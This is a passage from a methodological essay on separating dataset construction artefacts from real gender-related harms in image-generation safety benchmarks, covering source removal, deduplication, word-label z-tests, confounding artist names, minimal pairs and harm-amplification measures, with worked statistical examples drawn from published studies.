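Removing SafeGenExplicit56k would reduce the sexual share of the pool from nearly half to between 9% and 13%. The review's four groups of sexual prompts add up to 56,227, so the removal would leave 5,833 sexual prompts among the other 63,568, or 9.2%. The review's headline figure of 49%, applied to the whole pool, implies 58,585 sexual prompts, which would leave 8,191, or 12.9%. The lower estimate is probably more accurate, because Bavalatti and colleagues seem to have calculated the 49% from a smaller total.

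The result also depends on the assumption that 90% of SafeGenExplicit56k is sexual. With the count of 56,227, the remaining sexual share would be 18% if only 80% of the dataset were sexual, and 0.4% if all of it were. In each case, the sexual share falls by more than half.

The calculation for a single word is similar. Let s be the word's share of all the words in the pool, s₁ its share in the source to be removed, and a that source's share of the pool's text. The word's share in the rest is

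(s − a × s₁) / (1 − a)

If SafeGenExplicit56k made up 40% of the text and "woman" made up 6% of its words (both invented figures), removing the dataset would lower the word's share of the remaining text from 3.16% to about 1.3%. An analyst has to count words to find the dataset's share of the text, because a dataset of short captions can supply nearly half the prompts but much less of the text.

A large drop shows that the figure for the whole pool mostly describes one source, but the word could still reflect a real harm that only this source covers. Similarly, if only one of eight hospitals has a maternity ward, removing its records makes real pregnancies almost disappear from the data.

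A small drop can also mislead if two sources overlap. If P4D largely copies I2P, as their similar scores suggest, removing either one leaves most of its prompts in the pool. The analyst should remove them together and also try removing every dataset that came from Lexica.

A similar comparison can reveal what a classifier learned from one source. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) trained one text classifier on a group of datasets, a second on all but one of them, and a third on the missing dataset alone. They measured how strongly each classifier associated every keyword with every label, then subtracted the second classifier's scores from the first's. The difference always resembled the missing dataset's pattern more than any other dataset's. The datasets covered emotions, writers' native languages and medical texts, and some groups had only three or four datasets. Still,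 a filter trained on the pooled image prompts could well keep associations that come only from SafeGenExplicit56k.

### Merge near-duplicates and recount

Next, the analyst groups near-duplicate prompts and counts each group once. Suppose 300 of 1,000 prompts contain "woman", and 200 of those are versions of a single prompt. Counting the 200 as one leaves 801 prompts, 101 of them with the word, so its share falls from 30% to 12.6%.

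Keeping one caption from each group can create a new problem. "A woman on a bed" and "a man on a bed" may be similar enough to merge, and the choice of which to keep would then affect the gender count. It is safer to keep all the captions and give each one in a group of m a weight of 1/m. A group with three captions about women and one about a man then adds 0.75 to the count for women and 0.25 to the count for men. The analyst should also try several similarity thresholds, because a loose one merges requests that are really different. (This may have happened to some of the AdvBench prompts that Golchin and Wetter merged.)

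If a word's share falls when repeated texts are counted only once, repetition had raised it. But people may repeat a request because many of them want the same thing, as with the template for sexual stories that 211 WildChat users sent 3,903 times. Counting the template once per user is probably best, because counting it only once overall would hide the demand and counting every copy would exaggerate it. Repetition in captions written by a program is not evidence of demand, because no users sent them.

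### Look for traces of the program that wrote the text

A word's share may also stay high after merging because a program used the same phrase in thousands of otherwise different sentences. The best evidence for this comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads one sentence (the premise) and decides whether a second (the hypothesis) follows from it, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). In the SNLI dataset, the premises are photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis for each label.

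Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the crowdworkers' instructions to three language models. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, which is more than a fifth of the about 44,500 it wrote if the three labels are equally common. Mistral, a smaller model, wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. Both phrases are convenient because they contradict almost any photo of people doing something else.

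Words in a dataset can also come from the instructions its writers were given. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) points out that the crowdworkers' guidelines included a sample contradiction about pets on a couch. "Couch" became typical of contradictions written by both the crowdworkers and Mistral. An analyst of NSFW-200 should therefore check whether the dataset's most common words appear in the examples in the Reddit guideline that its makers used.

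Words for gender and the body can become correlated with a label in the same way. Crowdworkers wrote "naked" to contradict descriptions of clothing, and when the word appears in an SNLI hypothesis, the label is "contradiction" 88% of the time. When "his" appears in a hypothesis written by GPT-4, the label is "neutral" 82% of the time, probably because GPT-4 made hypotheses neutral by adding details about a person's friends or plans. A classifier trained on these sentences could treat "his" as evidence that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

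In a pool of image prompts, the analyst can check whether a suspicious phrase, such as "laying bed", occurs in only one source and whether it appears there with unrelated subjects. A clear trace, such as "araffe" in SafeGenExplicit56k, proves that a program wrote the text, but the woman in the caption may still be in the picture, since a captioner can garble a word and describe the image correctly. Finding no trace proves very little, because the phrases a fluent model repeats can look like ordinary English.

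### Test the link between a word and its label

A filter can't learn much from a word that is equally typical of safe and unsafe prompts, however frequent it is. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test for words that are more typical of one label. Let n be the number of prompts that contain the word, p the share of them with the label "unsafe", and p₀ the share to expect if the word and the label had no connection. The test statistic is

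z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Suppose 1,000 prompts contain "woman" and 900 of them are unsafe. In the pooled image datasets, 25.6% of the prompts are benign, so p₀, the overall unsafe share, is 0.744. The difference is 0.156 and the standard error is 0.0138, which gives a z of about 11.

Gardner and colleagues chose p₀ differently, setting it to one half for two labels and to one third for the three labels in SNLI, which are about equally common. In the image pool, a p₀ of one half would make a word look suspicious even if it had no connection to the label. A word that appears in 1,000 prompts, 744 of them unsafe, has exactly the average unsafe share but would have a z of about 15. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the definition behind the test works just as well if it only requires the word to be independent of the label and doesn't require the labels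 to be equally common. That justifies using the average share as p₀.

An analyst who tests every word also needs a stricter threshold, because some words will pass an ordinary one by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000. A word then needs a z of about 5 to pass, and the word in the example is well above that.

But the pool average may be the wrong comparison. Suppose 90% of SafeGenExplicit56k were unsafe, in which case about 61% of the other datasets would be. If all 1,000 prompts came from SafeGenExplicit56k, 900 unsafe prompts would be exactly the expected number and z would be 0. If 900 came from there and 100 from the other datasets, the expected number would be about 871 and z would be about 2.9. The word would seem linked to the label mostly because it is frequent in a dataset where almost everything is unsafe.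 The analyst should therefore compare each prompt with the average for its own source.

Near-duplicates can have a similar effect. If the 1,000 prompts came in groups of ten and each group had a single label, there would be only 100 independent cases, and z would fall from 11 to 3.6. (Gardner and colleagues count a word again each time it appears in the same example, which can also inflate n. Counting it once per prompt avoids this.)

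The size of the dataset also affects which words pass the threshold of 5. With a p₀ of 0.744, a word that appears in 100 prompts needs an unsafe share of about 96% to pass, while one that appears in 10,000 prompts needs only 77%. As with the z-scores for word frequency, the analyst therefore also has to look at the size of the link, here the gap between p and p₀.

To explain how such links arise, Gardner and colleagues imagine someone who collects examples from a balanced source but sometimes rejects one because a word seems wrong for its label. In a dataset of image prompts, this could be a person who looks for harmless prompts and skips some of those about women. If 200 prompts contain "woman", half of them safe, and the collector rejects half of the safe ones, then 100 unsafe and 50 safe prompts remain. The unsafe share has risen from one half to two thirds. In general, if the collector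 rejects a share r of the safe prompts with the word, the unsafe share becomes

1 / (2 − r)

Collecting more prompts in the same way doesn't bring this share back to one half, and only makes the link easier to detect. Adding more collectors helps if their habits differ, but much less if they all follow the same instructions. In the example with 900 unsafe prompts out of 1,000, the numbers would fit a collector who had rejected about two thirds of the safe prompts with the word, leaving 100 where about 310 would be expected.

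Gardner and colleagues also checked whether trained models learn these links. For each label in SNLI, they took the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest, and gave a model each word on its own. The high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-scoring words did. On a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was only about 2 points. The team admits that single words are very unnatural input, but it would be easy to give a prompt filter just the word "woman" and check its output.

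The main objection is that a word may predict a label because of a real pattern in the world. Gardner and colleagues count any link between a single word and a label as an artefact, even the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews. They accept that this link is real and useful for sorting reviews, but they want to test whether a model understands language, and "amazing" can also appear in a sarcastic review. Their definition is much broader than that of a construction artefact. In a random sample of the requests users sent to Grok in early January 2026, "her" might well have had a high z-score because so many users were asking Grok to undress women.

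Eisenstein argues that a link between a word and a label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation, and that only knowledge of the subject can show whether the correlation is spurious. Swapping one actor's name for another in a film review shouldn't change its label as positive or negative, even if one of them mostly appears in good films. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" in a pizza review does change the label. In a request for a portrait in a garden, "woman" looks more like the actor's name. But in a request for a topless picture, under a rule that permits topless men and forbids topless women, the label depends on that word.

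Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, "not" has a z-score of 0, although adding it to a sentence can reverse the meaning. A low z-score for "woman" therefore wouldn't prove that gender never affects which prompts count as unsafe.

### Train a classifier on single words

The z-test covers one word at a time, but many weak clues can add up. To measure their combined effect, an analyst can train a simple classifier on the words each prompt contains, without using their order.

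The idea comes from research on natural language inference. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on single words and two-word sequences from the hypotheses alone. Telling whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise should be nearly impossible without seeing the premise. Yet the classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Adam Poliak and other researchers found similar problems in several datasets that year, and *HypoNLI* (2020) takes the term "hypothesis-only bias" from their work.

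Researchers still use the method. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trained a simple classifier on single words and signs of negation. The classifier predicted with over 78% accuracy whether a larger model, given only the hypothesis, would assign high confidence to a label. A few obvious words therefore seem to explain much of what the larger model had learned.

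High accuracy means less for image prompts, because the classifier sees the whole request, and an explicit sexual word is a good reason to expect an unsafe label. The analyst can get closer to the original test by giving the classifier only words that shouldn't decide the label, such as "woman", "man", "her", "his" and "body". Its accuracy then has to exceed 74.4%, the accuracy of always answering "unsafe" on the pool.

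Testing the classifier on another dataset shows which clues are specific to the dataset it was trained on. Proebsting and Poliak did this with the hypotheses written by the crowdworkers and by the three language models. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.33.

| Tested on | Trained on crowdworkers | Trained on Llama 2 | Trained on Mistral | Trained on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
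| Llama 2 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Mistral | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences falls from 0.92 on GPT-4's sentences to 0.51 on the crowdworkers'. Some of that drop occurs because the crowdworkers' labels are harder to guess from words, since even a classifier trained on their own sentences reaches only 0.64. That score is 31 percentage points better than guessing, while the classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences is 18 points better. So more than half of the useful clues transfer, and the rest are specific to the crowdworkers.

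A clue that works on a second dataset can still be an artefact. The classifier trained on the crowdworkers' sentences scored higher on GPT-4's sentences (0.82) than on the crowdworkers' own (0.64). GPT-4 had the same instructions and photo captions as the crowdworkers, and SNLI may also have been in its training data. Similarly, if "woman" predicts the unsafe label in both I2P and Tox1K, the reason could be that both datasets draw on Lexica.

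A shared labeller can create the same false agreement. GPT-4o mini labelled every prompt in the pool, so if it tends to label prompts as sexual when they mention a woman, the link will appear in all eight datasets. The most convincing test would use two datasets that have different origins and were labelled by different people. SafeGenExplicit56k would be a poor choice for either, because it has few benign prompts to learn from.

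If the word is misleading, deleting the prompts that contain it may not help. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing every contradiction with the word "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two categories and make it a clue to those instead. Similarly, a filter trained on data without any unsafe prompts about women could learn that "woman" means "safe". Gururangan and colleagues would rather balance such words across the labels.

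They also used their classifier to divide SNLI's test set into easy examples, which it had labelled correctly, and hard examples, which it had not. Three leading models of the time were 85% to 87% accurate on the whole test set but only 69% to 73% accurate on the hard examples. The makers of a safety filter could report its results in the same way. A filter that does well only on the easy prompts may have learned little more than a list of words.

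### Control for companion words

"Woman" can also seem to cause unsafe images when another word in the same prompts is the real cause. Image prompts often name an artist whose style the user wants, and Bavalatti and colleagues found artists' names among the most prominent two-word sequences in individual datasets. Some of these artists are known for nudes, so their names can lead to nude images even when the prompt contains no sexual words.

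In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave three successive versions of Stable Diffusion 1,334 prompts that seemed likely to produce unsafe images, and made ten images per prompt with each version. Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged an average of 20.9% of the images from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from version XL.

Version 2.1's developers had filtered sexual images out of its training data, and it produced fewer of them when prompts used explicit words. But prompts that named artists could still produce nudity. A request for simple geometric art in the style of Bouguereau, a painter known for his female figures, produced nude women in versions 1.5 and 2.1. When another prompt named the erotic comics artist Milo Manara and asked for clothes, version 1.5 left the clothes out, and version 2.1 drew women whose clothes didn't cover them.

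Version XL produced no nudity for either prompt and usually kept to the requested style. Wu and colleagues chose their case studies from prompts that had done badly in version 1.5 and better in XL, so these examples exaggerate the improvement. The examples still show that an artist's name can be a risk in one model and harmless in another.

To find out whether "woman" matters once these names are taken into account, an analyst can split the prompts into those that name such an artist and those that don't. Within each group, the analyst then compares how often prompts with and without the word are unsafe. In this invented example, a prompt counts as unsafe if a detector flagged at least half of its images.

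| | Prompts with "woman" | Prompts without "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a listed artist | 320 of 400 unsafe (80%) | 80 of 100 unsafe (80%) |
| Naming no listed artist | 120 of 600 unsafe (20%) | 180 of 900 unsafe (20%) |
| All prompts | 440 of 1,000 unsafe (44%) | 260 of 1,000 unsafe (26%) |

Overall, prompts with "woman" are unsafe much more often, but within each row the word makes no difference. The whole gap arises because prompts with "woman" name these artists four times as often. An analyst could make this comparison on I2P without generating any images, because its file already gives the share of flagged images for each prompt.

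With many companion words, separate tables become too small, and a logistic regression is more practical. If p is the probability that a prompt is unsafe, the model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × woman + β₂ × artist

where "woman" and "artist" are 1 if the prompt contains such a word and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, β₁ is 0. The analyst can add terms for other companions, such as "full body", which is common in requests for character designs. Wu and colleagues list a phrase with those words among the indirect sexual keywords in their data.

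If the link disappears, the companion words can account for it statistically, but they may not be its cause. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), spurious correlations arise when some third factor is connected to both the text and the label. Here, that factor could be what the user wants. Someone who wants a nude picture of a woman may write both "woman" and "Manara", in which case controlling for the artist's name would remove part of a real pattern in what people request. If the link remains, the analyst may have missed a companion word. Wu and colleagues list only ten artists, all from prompts in their own test.

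Some companion words are also misleading. If users mostly ask for clothes when they expect a nude, "clothes" could become a sign of an unsafe prompt. An artist's name can also bring women into the pictures when the prompt mentions no people, and a count of "woman" in the prompts would miss them. When Wu and colleagues asked for images in the style of Miles Johnston, known for surreal pencil drawings, all three versions drew more women than men, and many of the women version 1.5 drew were nude.

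## Which controlled comparisons separate an artefact from a real harm?

Testers can sometimes trace a word to a captioner or a search term by examining the text alone, but they have to run the image model to learn whether it treats women and men differently. A higher unsafe rate for women can come from the prompts, the model, the detector or a combination of these. A controlled comparison holds some of them constant to isolate the effect of the others.

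### Splitting a gap into topic mix and treatment

Suppose 80% of a benchmark's prompts about women are sexual, compared with 30% of those about men. On sexual prompts, a model's unsafe rate is 50% for women and 45% for men. On all other prompts, it is 20% for both. The totals are

women: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%

men: 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 20% = 27.5%

The gap is 16.5 percentage points, although the rates for women and men never differ by more than 5 points on the same kind of prompt. To split the gap, take the difference between the two groups' shares of each category and multiply it by the average unsafe rate there. The sum over the categories is the contribution of topic mix. Then do the reverse, multiplying the average share by the difference in unsafe rates, to get the contribution of unequal treatment:

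topic mix: (0.8 − 0.3) × 47.5% + (0.2 − 0.7) × 20% = 13.75 points

unequal treatment: 0.55 × (50% − 45%) + 0.45 × (20% − 20%) = 2.75 points

Five-sixths of the gap therefore comes from topic mix. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in countries with different age structures.

Using averages is a compromise, because the 5-point difference on sexual prompts would contribute 4 points if both groups had the women's mix of topics and 1.5 points if both had the men's. Readers can calculate all three versions if testers publish the rates for each category.

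The split doesn't explain why either part exists. The 13.75 points are an artefact if the sexual prompts about women are captions from a pornography site, but they may be justified if independent data on victims shows a similar imbalance. The 2.75 points may partly come from the detector's errors. If the detector had 90% sensitivity and NudeNet's false positive rates for nudes in art, correcting for them would leave about 1.1 points of unequal treatment.

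The prompts can also contribute to the 2.75 points, because "sexual" is a broad category. If the sexual prompts about women mostly ask for nudity and those about men mostly ask for underwear, they could account for some of those points even if the model treats identical requests the same way.

### Changing only the gendered word

Minimal pairs address this last problem. A tester writes "a woman reading on a beach" and "a man reading on a beach", and generates a picture from each with the same random seed, the number that determines the noise a diffusion model starts from. Pictures that start from the same noise often have a similar layout, so fewer of the differences between them are due to chance.

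Suppose a tester uses 50 such pairs of prompts with ten seeds each, which gives 500 pairs of pictures.

| | Picture of the man is unsafe | Picture of the man is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the woman is unsafe | 60 | 50 |
| Picture of the woman is safe | 20 | 370 |

The unsafe rate is 22% for women (110 of 500) and 16% for men (80 of 500). Only the 70 pairs with different results contribute to this gap. If gender made no difference, about 35 of them would go each way, but here the split is 50 to 20. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, compares the two numbers:

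z = (50 − 20) / √(50 + 20) = 3.6

If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the pictures as two unrelated sets, z would be only about 2.4.

The calculation assumes that the 500 pairs are independent, but the ten pairs from one prompt usually aren't. It is safer to calculate the gap for each of the 50 prompts and then test whether the average gap differs from zero. If two prompts supplied 20 of the 30 extra unsafe pictures of women, the result would mostly reflect those two prompts.

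Changing any word can change a picture, even with a fixed seed, so a tester should also try swaps that ought to make no difference, such as "beach" and "shore". If these often produce gaps as large as the one between "woman" and "man", the gendered result isn't convincing.

### When the two prompts ask for different things

Swapping a gendered word in a prompt can change more than gender. "Girl" often refers to an adult, while "boy" usually means a child. A woman's swimsuit normally covers her chest and a man's doesn't, so a model can follow both prompts correctly and still show more skin for the man. Before generating pictures, testers can ask people whether the two prompts in each pair call for the same degree of exposure, and drop the pairs that don't.

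A gendered word can also carry more associations in a model than it does for a reader. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated 26,400 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Their prompts had the form "Front photo of a [attribute] [race] [gender]", with attributes such as "happy", "untrustworthy" and "attractive", or no attribute at all. They used CLIP to compare the faces generated without an attribute to the "attractive" and "unattractive" ones. In version 3.5, the women's faces without an attribute were closer to the attractive ones, and the men's were closer to the unattractive ones. The model therefore seems to treat "woman" partly as "attractive woman".

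That is a reason to keep the pair, because testers want to find such assumptions. Adding "attractive" to both prompts would make the model interpret them more similarly, but it would hide part of the difference that ordinary users encounter.

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, built prompts from "man", "woman" or "non-binary person" and descriptions that GPT-4 had classed as positive, negative or neutral. Some of the adjectives are awkward to swap between genders. In its list, GPT-4 labelled "handsome" as typically for men and "beautiful" as typically for women. The positive words also include "voluptuous" and "sensuous", which could make a picture more sexual regardless of gender.

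Sixty women and non-binary people in Britain rated 1,200 of the images from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). The images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, whose makers say they trained it only on safe images. According to the paper's summary, 22% of the images contained explicit content, but this figure is the share of ratings from 4 to 6 on a question about "nudity or sexualised" images, which is a much looser standard.

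Dinkar and colleagues report that neutral prompts about women received lower ratings than several other groups of prompts, including positive prompts about men (by 0.62 points) and negative prompts about women (by 0.47). But neutral prompts about men received almost the same ratings as neutral prompts about women.

| Type of prompt | Difference between men and women, in rating points | Adjusted p-value |
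|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.045 | 1.000 |
| Negative | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Positive | 0.429 | 0.033 |

The low ratings for neutral prompts about women therefore come mainly from the neutral wording. Ratings for women and men differ substantially only for positive prompts, where the paper's interpretation implies that pictures of men were more sexualised.

The direction of that gap is uncertain. The paper's tables don't state which average was subtracted from which. The statistical function the paper names normally subtracts the first group from the second, but the paper's interpretation assumes the reverse. If the function's usual order applies, positive prompts about women received higher ratings than those about men, and neutral prompts about women had the highest ratings of all nine groups instead of the lowest. The original ratings would settle this. Either way, ratings for women and men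 were nearly equal on neutral and negative prompts.

The study also compares group averages instead of matched pairs. Its p-values seem to treat all 3,600 ratings as independent, although three people rated each picture and every prompt produced four pictures. The p-value of 0.033 for positive prompts is therefore probably too low.

Dinkar and colleagues conclude that negative prompts led to more sexualised pictures regardless of gender. Their numbers support this for women and men, if the paper's direction is right, but for non-binary people the ratings for negative and neutral prompts differed by only 0.01. One possible reason for the effect is that a description such as "flabby" or "bony" is hard to illustrate without showing the body. In that case, the effect would come from the word's reference to the body rather than from its being an insult.

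The prompts by Doh and colleagues are closer to true minimal pairs, because each model produced 200 pictures of women and 200 of men for every combination of attribute and race. Differences in topic therefore can't explain why an NSFW detector flagged the pictures of women more often in both versions of Stable Diffusion. The detector may be partly responsible, as Doh and colleagues acknowledge. It appears to be the one that Leu and colleagues audited under the name NSFW-CNN, which wrongly flagged women more often than men. That audit counted only the detector's "porn" category, while Doh and colleagues also counted "hentai" and "sexy", so their false positive rates could be higher.

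The team saw more bare necks, shoulders and cleavage in the pictures of women in both versions, which suggests that the models also contributed to the gap. But a portrait of a woman in a low-cut top isn't necessarily harmful, and people who know what a study is looking for may notice it more readily. To separate the two contributions, raters could judge a mix of flagged and unflagged pictures without seeing the prompts or the detector's results.

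### Prompts that name no gender

If a prompt doesn't mention gender, the model may draw a man or a woman. The number of nude women in its pictures depends on how many women it draws and how often it draws them nude. In the following example, two models each produced 1,000 pictures, each showing one person.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women drawn | 700 | 500 |
| Men drawn | 300 | 500 |
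| Nude women | 140 (20% of women) | 140 (28% of women) |
| Nude men | 60 (20% of men) | 60 (12% of men) |

An analysis that counts only nude women and nude men would find 140 and 60 for both models. Model A draws too many women but shows women and men nude at the same rate, while model B draws equal numbers of each but shows women nude at more than twice the rate of men. A developer would need to correct the share of women in model A's pictures and the higher rate of female nudity in model B's. For a user who never asked for nudity, though, the total number of nude pictures may matter more than the cause.

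In a test by Wu and colleagues, prompts named the artist Miles Johnston but no gender, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew mostly women, many of them nude. Such prompts could produce more nude women than nude men simply because the model drew more women. To judge whether it is more likely to draw a woman nude than a man, readers also need the total number of women and men it drew, which can vary as much as it did between Bagel and Janus Pro.

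Detection counts are even harder to interpret than picture counts. NudeNet marks individual body parts, so one topless woman can add two detections to the total. Testers who want to compare people should count each person once.

Using software to count the women and men in generated images introduces another source of error. Doh and colleagues ran the faces generated from their prompts through three gender classifiers. When the prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5 included no attribute, one classifier, DeepFace, recognised all the men but only 76.5% of the women, and only 58.5% of the Black women. Another, FairFace, recognised 99.8% of the women, so most of DeepFace's mistakes can't be due to images that failed to show a woman.

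If DeepFace counted the people drawn by model B with these error rates, it would find about 382 women and 618 men instead of 500 of each. Even if every nudity label were correct, dividing the 140 nude women and 60 nude men by those counts would exaggerate the gap, giving nudity rates of 37% for women and 10% for men instead of 28% and 12%.

The error can also depend on the rest of the prompt. DeepFace recognised only 9.7% of the women when the prompt described them as "unhappy". In version 3.5, these faces tended to look older and wear no makeup. A tester who used DeepFace to compare happy and unhappy people could easily mistake its errors for a change in whom the model draws.

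### The bias amplification paradox

Testers sometimes compare a model's images with its training data to check for bias amplification, where the model makes a bias in the data worse. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show that this comparison can easily go wrong. They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion and its training dataset, LAION. For each occupation, they took 500 training images whose captions mention it and generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer".

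Let T be the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and G the percentage in the generated ones. The amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Suppose women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. Those shares are 25 and 40 points away from an even split, so the bias amplification, A, is 15 points. Averaged over the occupations and prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify bias by 12.57 points.

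However, an average of 59.5% of the captions mentioned gender, while none of the prompts did. Captions are also more likely to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

Suppose 25 out of 100 mechanics in the training images are women. Removing the images whose captions mention gender leaves 8 women and about 52 men, so 13% of the remaining mechanics are women. A model could draw 13% women just by reproducing the images whose captions resemble the prompt. Compared with all the training images, it would seem to have amplified the bias by about 12 points.

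Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer by selecting training captions that had no gender words, were worded similarly to the prompts, or both. In a final test, they used the training captions as prompts.

| Texts compared | Average amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Prompts and all captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Prompts and captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
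| Prompts and the most similar captions | 6.76 points |
| Prompts and the most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Captions used as prompts, and the same captions | 0.68 points |

Combining both restrictions removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification, and using identical texts removed 95% of it. The identical-text result is a lower bound on amplification because many captions state the person's gender, and the model generated the stated gender 98.41% of the time, which leaves little room for amplification. For captions without gender words, average amplification in this test was 2.05 points.

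The remaining 4.35 points are spread unevenly over the prompts. Amplification was 1.11 points with "A photo of the face of", which could be due to chance, and 8.72 points with "A portrait photo of", which is too large to be due to chance. Some of the remaining gap may be real amplification, and some may come from differences between captions and prompts that the team didn't remove. The CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts could also introduce bias from its own training data, which isn't public.

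The averages leave out occupations in which the majority switched from one gender to the other. If women made up 60% of the training images for a job and 20% of the generated ones, the averages would exclude that job despite the 40-point drop. The results show that much of the measured amplification was an artefact, but they don't cover every change the model made.

The study concerns occupations, but a comparison of nudity would face the same problem. To test whether Stable Diffusion sexualises women more than its training data does, researchers should compare its pictures with training images whose captions resemble the prompts. A model that shows no amplification could still be harmful, because a model that copies sexualised training data still produces sexualised pictures.

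### Comparing the picture with the request

Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, compare each picture with its own prompt instead. If H(t) is the harm score of a prompt t, H(i) the score of the resulting image i, and τ a threshold that the tester chooses, harm amplification occurs when

H(i) > H(t) + τ

With a threshold of 0.2, a prompt that scores 0.1 and produces an image that scores 0.7 counts as harm amplification, but a prompt and image that both score 0.9 do not. A dataset of explicit captions can therefore lead to a very high unsafe rate but little amplification, because the harmful content was already in the prompts. The measure helps separate the model's contribution from the dataset's.

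A score of 0.5 from a text classifier may not mean the same as 0.5 from an image classifier. Hao and colleagues propose three ways to deal with this:

- Distribution-based thresholds: group prompts by harm score and flag an image if it scores much higher than is usual for its group. The team set the thresholds at about the 95th percentile, using images from 497,157 prompts.
- Bucket flip: divide both scores into the same five levels and flag an image if its level is higher than the prompt's. This requires two classifiers with comparable scores.
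- CLIP comparison: measure how close the prompt and the image are to a list of harmful words, and flag the image if it is closer by more than a chosen amount. This doesn't need a safety classifier.

The team tested these methods on 1,125 pairs of prompts and images from Adversarial Nibbler. Five or six trained raters had judged each prompt and image separately, and a pair counted as harm amplification if a larger share of raters found the image harmful than found the prompt harmful. The methods worked much better for sexual content than for violence. The table breaks down the results for sexual content by the apparent gender of the people in the image. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were cases of amplification, and recall is the share of actual cases that the method flagged.

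| Method | Precision, women | Recall, women | Precision, men | Recall, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-based thresholds | 0.858 | 0.979 | 0.792 | 0.987 |
| Bucket flip | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.860 | 0.961 |
| CLIP comparison | 0.656 | 0.911 | 0.308 | 0.844 |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of flagged pairs per real case. For the CLIP comparison, this is about 1.4 for women and 2.7 for men, so the method overstates amplification for both. Because the overstatement is about twice as large for men, the women-to-men ratio would look about half as large as it is. The bucket flip distorts the counts much less, with 1.02 flagged pairs per real case for women and 1.12 for men.

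If real cases are rarer among men, false positives will make up a larger share of the flags for men even if the false positive rate is the same for both genders. The lower precision for men therefore doesn't prove that the CLIP comparison is biased against them.

Using the human labels, Hao and colleagues found significantly more sexual amplification in images of women than of men (p < 0.001), but no significant difference for violence (p = 0.492). The sexual amplification result is better evidence of a problem in the models than a raw unsafe rate, because it accounts for how explicit the prompts were and doesn't rely on an NSFW detector.

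The evidence still has weaknesses. Participants in Adversarial Nibbler were looking for such cases, so the dataset contains many successful attempts and few failures. If they mostly tried prompts about women, the measured gap could be larger than in a random sample. The definition is also broad, since a pair counts if no rater objects to the prompt and as few as one in five finds the image sexual. A program determined the gender of the people in the images, and the human raters may have applied different standards to women and men.

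Minimal pairs can help explain individual cases of amplification. When Hao and colleagues entered "black gay man", the model drew a shirtless man. They then changed one term at a time, keeping the same seed. Changing the term for race made little difference, but changing the term for sexual orientation made the pictures much less sexual. This example uses a single prompt, but repeating the test with many prompts and seeds would show whether "gay" has the same effect elsewhere.

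### Reading the results together

No single comparison can separate all the explanations. Minimal pairs remove differences in topic, but a detector can still be biased in how it scores the resulting pictures. Human raters can check the detector, ideally without seeing the prompts or knowing the study's purpose, but they may share some of its biases. Only independent evidence about victims can show whether a skew in the prompts reflects a real pattern of harm.

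The table applies to a benchmark that contains more sexual prompts about women than about men. "No gap" means that the tests were precise enough to rule out a difference that matters. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough. In the example with 500 pairs of pictures, the margin of error was about 3 points, so a similar test could miss a real difference of 2 points. Several explanations can apply at once. For example, if a gap shrinks but doesn't disappear when humans replace the detector, that suggests both the model and the detector contribute.

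| Minimal pairs scored by the detector | The same pictures scored by human raters | Independent evidence about victims | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | No gap | No similar skew | The skew in the prompts is a construction artefact |
| No gap | No gap | Similar skew | The prompts reflect a real harm pattern, and the model treats women and men alike |
| Higher rate for women | Similar gap | Either result | Model bias |
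| Higher rate for women | No gap | Either result | Detector bias |
| Higher rate for women | Smaller gap | Either result | Model bias and detector bias |
| No gap | Higher rate for women | Either result | Model bias that the detector hides |

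## Should a benchmark be balanced, or should it match the world?

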